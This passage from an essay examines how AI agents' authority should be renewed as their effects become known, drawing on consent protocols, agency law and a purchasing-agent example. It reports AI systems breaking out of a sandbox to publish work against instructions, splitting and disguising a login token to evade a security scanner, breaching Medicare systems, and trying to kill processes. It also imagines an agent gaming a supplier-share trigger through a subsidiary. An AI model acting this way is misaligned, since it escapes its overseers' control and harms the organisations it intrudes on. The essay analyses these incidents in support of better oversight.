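2. Before using the service, the agent goes through every clause and records whether it understood the clause and whether it disputes it. If it disputes one, it can still use the functions which that clause doesn't govern.
3. Before each later action, the agent records the relevant clause, its decision and its reasons.
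4. When one of three events makes the consent out of date, the agent must consent again before continuing. It links the new record to the old one, which stays on file.

The three events are a new version of the service's policy, a change in the agent's capability and a change in the identity of the human principal. The service can ignore some of them. Kadaboina suggests that a financial service might require renewal after any change, while a low-stakes one might require it only after a new version of the policy.

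To detect a change in capability, the agent computes a fingerprint, a short code based on its model's identifier, its tool list, and settings such as its standing instructions. Changing any of these changes the code. The service can't check the fingerprint independently, so it has to trust the agent. The agent's behavior could also change while its fingerprint stayed the same, for example if it built up a large store of notes about customers.

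The change-of-principal trigger applies only when the principal becomes a different person. If the shop has a new owner, the agent must consent again in her name. The agent doesn't have to do so when the existing owner lowers the refund limit from $100 to $50, because the principal is still the same person.

Kadaboina leaves two practical questions open. The first is which changes should require new consent. At present, any change in the fingerprint does, even a small edit to the agent's instructions that has no effect on how it reads a policy. Ethics committees face a similar difficulty when they decide which changes are material. The second is whether an agent halfway through a long task should stop at once or have a grace period to finish.

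The agent itself gives the renewed consent. Kadaboina has a reasonable argument for this, based on experience building a system that recorded users' acceptance of new terms at a consumer technology company. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. An agent can read every clause and recheck the relevant ones before each action, so its records could be far more informative than a click.

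But reading new terms carefully doesn't entitle the agent to accept them for someone else. The shop's owner may never see the new policy or learn that the agent has agreed to it. Reauthorization is a fresh decision by the principal, and Anumati doesn't require one. An extension under development would refer some cases to a governance agent, but that could also leave the owner out of the decision.

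Kadaboina checked the design in three ways. A program searched every possible sequence of events within small limits, such as three policy updates and two capability changes, and found no violation of nine required properties. One property is that an agent whose capability changes must consent again before using the service. The reference software also has 35 tests of its basic rules. In a demonstration with two agents, the system blocked a request to profile customers' behaviour and allowed a statistical analysis. These checks are decent evidence that the rules are consistent and the system can be built. They provide little evidence about whether agents interpret policies correctly, and the design assumes that agents fill in their records in good faith.

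### Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization

Under Shajari's proposal, the principal sets a ceiling on the agent's authority. A separate program then calculates how much of that authority the current evidence justifies. Shajari calls the result the agent's effective authority. It can fall and rise again, but never above the ceiling.

The evidence might be a test of the agent, a security check or a report from a human reviewer. The program checks whether each piece is valid (genuine and up to date) and whether it applies to current conditions. For example, a test of a trading agent in calm markets is still valid during a crash, but it no longer applies. The program then determines which claims about the agent still have enough support and applies the principal's policy to decide what the agent may do.

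Each set of effective authority has a version number, which increases whenever that authority changes. Shajari illustrates this with a trade waiting in a queue. With figures from other examples in the same paper, it might go like this:

1. A trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000. The evidence that it trades safely comes from markets with volatility below a certain level.
2. The agent proposes an order worth $8,000. The system approves it under version 41, and it joins the queue.
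3. Volatility rises above that level, so the evidence no longer applies. Following the principal's policy, the program limits the agent to simulated trades under $1,000 with human approval. The version number rises to 42.
4. The order reaches the checkpoint in front of the broker, still marked 41. The checkpoint compares this with the current version and refuses the order.
5. The agent can apply again, but under version 42 it has no authority to place a real order for $8,000.

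The agent is the same program throughout, and nobody has edited the policy. A token valid until the evening would have allowed the trade.

The version number covers all of the agent's authority, so if the program changes one limit, every order in the queue needs new authorization, including orders the change doesn't affect. This takes some extra time but is the more cautious approach. However, if somebody withdraws a compliance clearance that applies to a single order, the agent's general authority stays the same, so the version number doesn't change and doesn't trigger new authorization. Shajari proposes a second number for such cases, but the prototype doesn't include it. A new version number also can't stop an order that the broker has already accepted.

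The testing so far is very limited. Shajari ran a prototype through prepared trading scenarios. It reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed, ignored irrelevant changes, and refused outdated orders before they reached a simulated broker. The software followed its rules in this one domain, with no real money at risk. The tests can't show whether those rules would prevent losses in a real market, let alone unfair refunds in a shop, and Shajari doesn't claim that they do.

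### Do observed effects count, and who decides?

The two proposals respond differently to the five kinds of change:

| What changes | Anumati | Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | New consent if the fingerprint changes | Recalculation if the evidence depended on the old version |
| The task | No trigger | Only if the policy or a time limit covers it |
| The surroundings | Only if the other service changes its policy | Recalculation if the evidence or policy depended on the old conditions |
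| The principal | Only if it is a different person | Recalculation if the principal changes the ceiling or the policy |
| What people know about the agent's effects | No trigger | Only if someone supplies the finding as evidence and the policy depends on it |

The refund agent shows why that final condition matters. Under Anumati, it could refuse twice as many complaints in broken English for years without having to renew any consent. This is partly because Anumati is meant to record whether an agent has accepted another service's terms, which may have nothing to do with how the shop treats its customers.

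Shajari's system could reduce the refund agent's authority, but only if somebody measured refusals by type of customer and fed in the results, and the owner's policy required a reduction when the gap in refusal rates became too large. Shajari counts observed behaviour as evidence, such as whether the agent follows instructions consistently, stays on its task and uses its tools reliably. The refund agent might do well on all of these while treating some customers unfairly. The system's log should include the outcomes of the agent's actions, so it might contain the refusal figures, but recording them doesn't by itself reduce the agent's authority.

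Some effects are also hard to measure. Shajari acknowledges that writing a social or ethical requirement into the system doesn't guarantee protection if nobody can reliably observe whether the agent meets it. For example, if a customer gives up after a curt reply, the only record may be a complaint that looks settled.

In Shajari's system, a person sets the ceiling and the policy in advance, and a program makes the decisions after that. The policy can require human approval for certain actions, and the program can refer a particular request to a person. Otherwise, the system need not tell the principal that her agent's authority has changed. Because people can set different policies, the same evidence can also lead to different results. For example, one trader's policy might ban all orders from a less-tested model, while another's might allow simulated orders.

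A program can sensibly reduce an agent's authority without waiting for the principal. An unnecessary pause in a shop's refunds delays them by a few hours, and the owner can reverse it. Restoring authority is different. The program could do so as soon as new evidence satisfied the policy the owner wrote in January, but by July she may know things about the agent that would have led her to write a stricter one.

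## Should an AI agent have to return for fresh authorization as its effects become known?

The shop's owner could write a stricter policy in July only if she knew by then what her agent had been doing. Under a duty to return, somebody would have to tell her and ask whether the agent should carry on. How useful this would be depends on how often she has to answer and whether she hears in time to act.

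### A purchasing agent and its main supplier

Suppose a manufacturer authorises an AI agent to buy parts from a list of approved suppliers, at up to $1,000 an order. The agent places 200 orders a week, all within its mandate. In January, a supplier called Northgate gets 30% of the orders. Northgate is often slightly cheaper, so the agent uses it a little more each week, and by the end of June its share is 85%. In April, the human buyer who used to place these orders leaves for another job. The firm doesn't replace him because the agent is doing his work.

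The firm now depends on one company for most of its parts, and nobody on the staff knows the other suppliers well. The purchasing manager, who approved the mandate on the firm's behalf, never chose either outcome.

Approving every order herself, at two minutes each, would have taken her 6 hours and 40 minutes a week, and she would probably still have missed the change. If Northgate's share rose steadily, it got only about four more of the 200 orders each week than the week before. Each order was for a part the firm needed, at a good price, from a supplier on the list. Surapani and colleagues argue that systems should authorize each action separately instead of relying on broad trust granted at the start. This works well for stopping one bad payment, but all 5,200 of these orders would have been approved.

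A quarterly review would have done better. In week 13, the manager would have seen that Northgate's share had reached about 57%, if her report broke down the orders by supplier.

The firm could also have required the manager to make a fresh decision once any supplier's share reached 50%. This trigger shouldn't rely on a single week's orders. If Northgate's underlying share had stayed at 45%, random variation would still have pushed its weekly share to 50% in about 9% of weeks, making a false alarm within six months about 90% likely. Counting orders in four-week blocks would have reduced the chance of a false alarm over those six months to under 2%. With the steady rise to 85%, the four-week trigger would most likely have gone off at the end of week 12.

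That is only a week before the quarterly review, but the gap depends on when the rise begins. If it had begun in week 7, the share would have been 45% at the first review, and the manager might have let that pass. The trigger would then have gone off around week 20, about six weeks before the next review in week 26, when the share would have been 72%.

| Check | Manager's time over 26 weeks | Northgate's share | The buyer's departure |
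|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each order | 173 hours | Probably missed | Missed |
| Quarterly review (3 hours each) | 6 hours | Caught in week 13 | Caught if she asks who could do the job without the agent |
| Trigger at 50% (1 hour to set up, 2 to decide) | 3 hours | Caught around week 12 | Missed |

The buyer's departure needs its own trigger, such as a notice to the manager whenever someone who could do the agent's job resigns. Firms won't anticipate every such event, which is a good reason to keep a periodic review as well.

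### Reasons for a duty to return

The manager based the mandate on what she knew in January, when the firm had several active suppliers and a buyer who could step in. The mandate let the agent choose suppliers but didn't mention concentrating orders with one of them, so she neither accepted nor rejected that outcome. She would have accepted it by telling the agent to use the cheapest supplier even if that supplier ended up with every order.

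The agent, or the company that developed it, is also likely to have the evidence first, because the order log records every purchase while the manager may see only a monthly total. But the agent may still miss the trend. If it handles each order in a fresh session, it may have no information about the previous 5,000 orders. A duty to return for fresh authorization therefore has to include tracking totals across orders.

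Reversing the change also gets harder. In week 12, nearly half of the orders still go to other suppliers, and the buyer is still there to call them. By week 26, those suppliers together get 30 orders a week instead of 140, and some may have withdrawn their discounts or promised their capacity to other customers. If the average order is $500 and Northgate raises its prices by 10%, the firm will pay an extra $8,500 a week until it finds an alternative.

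Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger version of this problem in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. If AI gradually takes over that work, people could lose influence over these institutions without any dramatic event, and may be unable to get it back.

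This argument is about where incentives could lead, and it doesn't show that any particular firm is losing control. A manufacturer that regrets losing its buyer can usually hire another. A duty to return would also do little about the wider problem. Even if every manager learned that her firm had come to depend on its agent, each might renew the mandate because her competitors had renewed theirs.

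### What agency law requires of a human buyer

Agency law already covers people who act for others, such as a buyer who places orders for an employer. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarises the US rules. It isn't binding, but courts often follow it. Under section 2.01, an agent's authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wishes at the time of acting. Section 2.02, which the casebook chapter *Agency Law* reprints, similarly refers to the agent's reasonable understanding "when the agent determines how to act". What a manager wanted in January is therefore evidence, but not proof, of what she wants in June.

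Two other sections bear directly on a duty to return. Under section 8.11, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows or should know, if the principal would want them or they are material to the agent's duties. The agent doesn't have to share facts if doing so would violate a superior duty to someone else. Under section 3.09, an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the agent acting on their behalf.

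A human buyer placing the orders would probably have had to tell the manager in week 12 that Northgate's share had passed 50%. His authority wouldn't have ended, because she might have been pleased with the savings. But if he had then read that Northgate was about to go bankrupt and was asking customers to pay in advance, he should have realised that she wouldn't want him to keep sending it money. His authority to do so would have ended even if she had said nothing.

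An agent should report a fact that might change the principal's mind, and should stop when it has good reason to think that she would say no. Trials should similarly require less evidence to warn participants than to stop the trial.

However, the law doesn't apply directly to software. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, so the purchasing program owes the manager no legal duties. The company that sells the program may be only a vendor, with no duty to report on suppliers. If the manager wants the protection she would have had with a human buyer, the firm should specify in the contract who must count the orders, what they must report and to whom.

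The principal can also limit the agent's duty to inform. For example, a manager can tell the agent not to mention suppliers until one reaches 70%. That seems right as long as the firm bears the risk, but she has no authority to waive a warning that other people need.

### An agent that OpenAI paused

OpenAI went through something close to reauthorization in 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI paused access to the model because of a few failures during limited use.

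In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked for entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to prevent outside access, and posted its entry on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The leak seems to have done little harm, but OpenAI could not undo the disclosure.

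In another case, a security scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and joined them again when it ran the program. OpenAI concluded that steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result that nobody would approve. The same is true of the purchasing agent's orders, although that agent didn't evade any controls.

After pausing access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who examines what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed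 to be low severity. It restored limited access, and by 20 July it had observed no serious circumvention in several weeks.

OpenAI suspended the agent's mandate after seeing its effects and then renewed it on stricter terms, which is what a duty to return is meant to achieve. A rule written in advance might not have produced that result, because OpenAI's earlier tests hadn't captured these failures. OpenAI could respond because it had started with a small group of users and was watching them.

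The evidence that the new terms are safe is modest, because the replays covered situations that OpenAI already knew about and OpenAI graded the remaining failures itself. In one "low-severity" failure, the model issued a command to shut down every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, and only a timeout prevented the command from succeeding. A drug company would face hard questions if it investigated its drug's side effects itself, decided which ones were minor and restarted its own trial.

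### Objections to asking again

People delegate work so that they don't have to make every decision. Approving each of the 200 parts orders a week would defeat that purpose, and would take the manager 173 hours over six months. Having the agent return only when a trigger is met would take three hours, so the same objection to it is weak. The duty to return is also only a default, so she can choose fewer triggers if the firm alone bears the consequences.

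A worse problem with frequent requests is that people stop reading them. The median user in Kadaboina's study spent less than four seconds on a screen of new terms. At that speed, the manager could approve a week's orders in about 13 minutes, which would save more than six hours, but would learn nothing about them. The firm's records would still show that a person had authorised every purchase, so anyone checking them could think there had been much more oversight than there was.

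A high approval rate doesn't prove that a manager is careless, though, because a careful manager will approve 99% of the orders if 99% of them are fine. The firm could test whether she is checking them by occasionally inserting one that she ought to reject, such as an order for a part it no longer uses.

False alarms also teach people to approve without looking. Suppose one agent session in 1,000 involves serious misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 90% of these but also stops 2% of harmless sessions. In 1,000 sessions, it will produce about 20 false alarms and 0.9 real ones. A user who has dismissed 20 alarms will find it natural to dismiss the next. OpenAI reports that it made the first version of its monitor deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt people less. This is sensible, but each reduction in false alarms may also let some real problems through, so the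 company should publish its rates of false alarms and missed problems.

A better request would be rare and specific. The manager is more likely to think about a message that Northgate's share has gone from 30% to 51% than about her two-hundredth order of the week. The request should also offer options besides yes and no, such as capping Northgate at half of the orders. But rarity doesn't guarantee attention. Most participants in the South African vaccine trial remembered signing another form but not why they had signed it.

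A third objection is that the manager can already revoke the mandate, so nobody needs to ask her. But, like a trial participant's right to withdraw, that power is of little use until she hears the news. Her position also changes once the buyer has left, because revoking the mandate would then leave the firm without anyone to order parts.

She may also not understand what she is told. The news about Northgate is simple, but a user who reads that an agent "reconstructed a credential at runtime" may not know whether to worry. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts. They write that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. A right to revoke supplies only some of these.

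The remedy is to describe consequences instead of mechanisms. Most people can make a decision if they are told, "The agent got around a security check to reach files you hadn't given it." If nobody can explain an effect that clearly, the principal should get expert help or allow the agent to do less until somebody can. Letting an agent proceed because an effect is too complicated to explain would give the most freedom to the agents that people understand least.

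### How far does the comparison with research go?

Participants in a drug trial who are asked to consent again are deciding about a risk to their own liver, whereas the purchasing manager asked to reauthorize an AI agent may be deciding about risks to other people, and her firm gains if she says yes.

Some of these people have no right to be asked. Northgate's competitors lose 110 orders a week between them, and one may have to lay off staff, but firms don't need their permission to buy elsewhere. But if Northgate were cheap because it dumped waste in a river, people downstream would have a serious complaint. The manager couldn't resolve it by authorising the agent again, because she can't consent for people she doesn't represent.

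In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) analyse a related problem with agents that operate a user's account on a website. In their economic model, an agent's provider invests too little in safety if users alone decide whether to use the agent, because some of the harm falls on the website and its other users. If the website can exclude any agent, people invest too little in useful automation. Zhang and Xu favour protecting access for agents that meet verifiable standards, including explicit authorization, easy revocation, audit records and limits on data use, while letting websites refuse the rest.

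Their simulations show how the model behaves with chosen values and don't measure real websites. The proposal gives one affected party, the website, some control but not a veto over everything. It works because the agent needs the website's cooperation. But the people downstream from Northgate have nothing the purchasing agent needs, so they have to rely on environmental law and on somebody telling them about the waste.

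The manager's own claim to be asked is also weaker than a participant's. She isn't taking an untested drug, and she can open the order log whenever she likes, whereas a participant can't see the results by treatment group. If she ignores the log for six months, she is partly to blame.

On the other hand, there is less reason to keep the news from her, because telling her about Northgate would not spoil an experiment. The reasons for asking again and the reasons for waiting are therefore both stronger in a trial than in the case of an ordinary business agent.

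The comparison works best if we separate the warning from the decision, which research usually combines. When researchers tell a participant about a liver risk, they warn her about her own safety and let her decide whether to continue. With an agent, the principal may be the one who decides, while somebody else needs the warning. The firm or developer should warn outsiders whether the principal has decided to carry on or has already stopped the agent.

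### Who should report what an agent has done?

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI model was researching Australian government spending on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI had meant it to use published statistics. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model found a way into non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, ran commands, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate figures. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, hadn't authorised any of this. OpenAI acknowledges this and apologises in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

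Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents that a minister released to parliament. Dates are in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model gets into the Medicare service. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public. | 83 |
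| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email. | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists. | 88 |

The Prime Minister's office and several security bodies didn't learn of the incident until nine days after the email. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, says in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He now thinks it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

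He is right. After four weeks, OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its public statement at the end of September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The delay hadn't produced a reliable account, and Services Australia spent those weeks unaware that its service was open to anyone who found the same weakness. A short warning on 12 August, followed by corrections, would have been much more useful.

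Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. The main difficulty with deciding who should report is that the developer often has the only records that reveal the problem, but also has reasons to delay, since the news may damage its reputation or lead to penalties. A trial sponsor is in a similar position, which is why its monitoring board is independent.

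Agents could report on themselves. Jenkins and colleagues suggest research on agents that flag questionable actions and report their own part in failures. This could be quick and cheap, but they warn that an agent may present a confident account that people trust too readily. The purchasing agent might truthfully report that consolidating orders had saved $18,000 but omit that the firm could no longer buy elsewhere. A separate program's count of orders by supplier would be harder for the agent to distort.

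In an ordinary firm, someone in the finance department could receive that count and check it, as long as they were somewhat independent of the purchasing team, which gets credit for the savings. A monitoring board would be far more oversight than a purchasing agent needs.

A developer testing a model that can break into government websites needs much more scrutiny. Independent reviewers should be able to examine its logs directly, because a company that chooses what to show them can leave out the worst sessions. Logs may contain private information, so Jenkins and colleagues recommend measures such as role-based access and separate retention rules for routine data and evidence. The reviewers should also be able to contact affected organisations without the developer's permission. Otherwise, they could know about a breach for weeks while the company that caused it decides whether to tell those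 affected.

Australia is considering part of this. In November 2026, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator and significant penalties. OpenAI supports mandatory reporting and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), has promised to notify affected parties immediately in future.

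A deadline that starts when the developer discovers a breach would have covered only 29 of the 83 days before the email. For the other 54, OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach. It found the Medicare breach while reviewing old sessions after its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. A strict deadline could discourage developers from looking, so the rule should also require them to check their agents' sessions within a set time. These checks can be expensive. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on its review, which has led it to notify over 100 organisations. But the review goes back to November 2025, and prompt monitoring should leave less of a backlog.

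### Which rule should apply?

Jenkins and colleagues treat several practical details as open research questions, including who should watch for changes after an agent is in use, who may suspend its approval, and what evidence should be enough to restore it. The answers probably vary with the stakes, but some rules are clearly better than others for particular kinds of agent.

An agent doesn't need a duty to return when its mistakes are small, easy to reverse and borne by the principal. For example, someone whose agent sorts her holiday photos can check the albums whenever she likes. But under the same rule, the manufacturer would discover its dependence on Northgate only when prices went up.

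Fixed review dates are simple, and a good reviewer can notice problems that nobody predicted. But with a quarterly review, a problem that is equally likely to begin at any time waits six and a half weeks on average. That delay is acceptable for supplier concentration but far too long for an agent that has started evading security controls.

Effect-based triggers are faster and require a decision only when there is something to decide, but somebody has to choose the right effect and threshold. A 40% trigger would probably have alerted the manager in week 8, four weeks earlier than the 50% one, but it would also raise more false alarms in firms that have good reason to favour one supplier. An agent instructed to minimise cost might also keep Northgate at 49% and place further orders through its subsidiary. This risk is realistic, since OpenAI's model rebuilt a login token to get past a scanner.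 The trigger should count companies under the same ownership together, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit the count.

Authority that lapses unless the principal renews it offers the best protection against agents that everyone has forgotten. But it also stops an agent when the principal simply hasn't replied. If the manager is on holiday when the mandate expires, 200 orders a week stop and the factory may run out of parts.

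A partial lapse would avoid this. If the manager didn't answer within a week of the 50% trigger, the agent could keep buying parts but couldn't give Northgate more than half of the orders. By week 26, this would divert 70 orders a week to other suppliers. If their parts cost 3% more, the firm would pay an extra $1,050 a week, a reasonable price for keeping other suppliers until she replied. But an agent that has broken into somebody else's system should stop completely, because a delay in its work does little harm compared with another breach.

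For the purchasing agent, the best arrangement is probably a trigger on supplier share, another on the loss of staff who can do the job, and a quarterly review for anything else. Only a person should be able to restore authority after a trigger has reduced it. The manager should also be able to say no in practice. The firm could check this by switching the agent off for one day each quarter and asking staff to place that day's 40 orders themselves. If they can't, the manager should know before she renews the mandate, because it has become very hard for her to end it.
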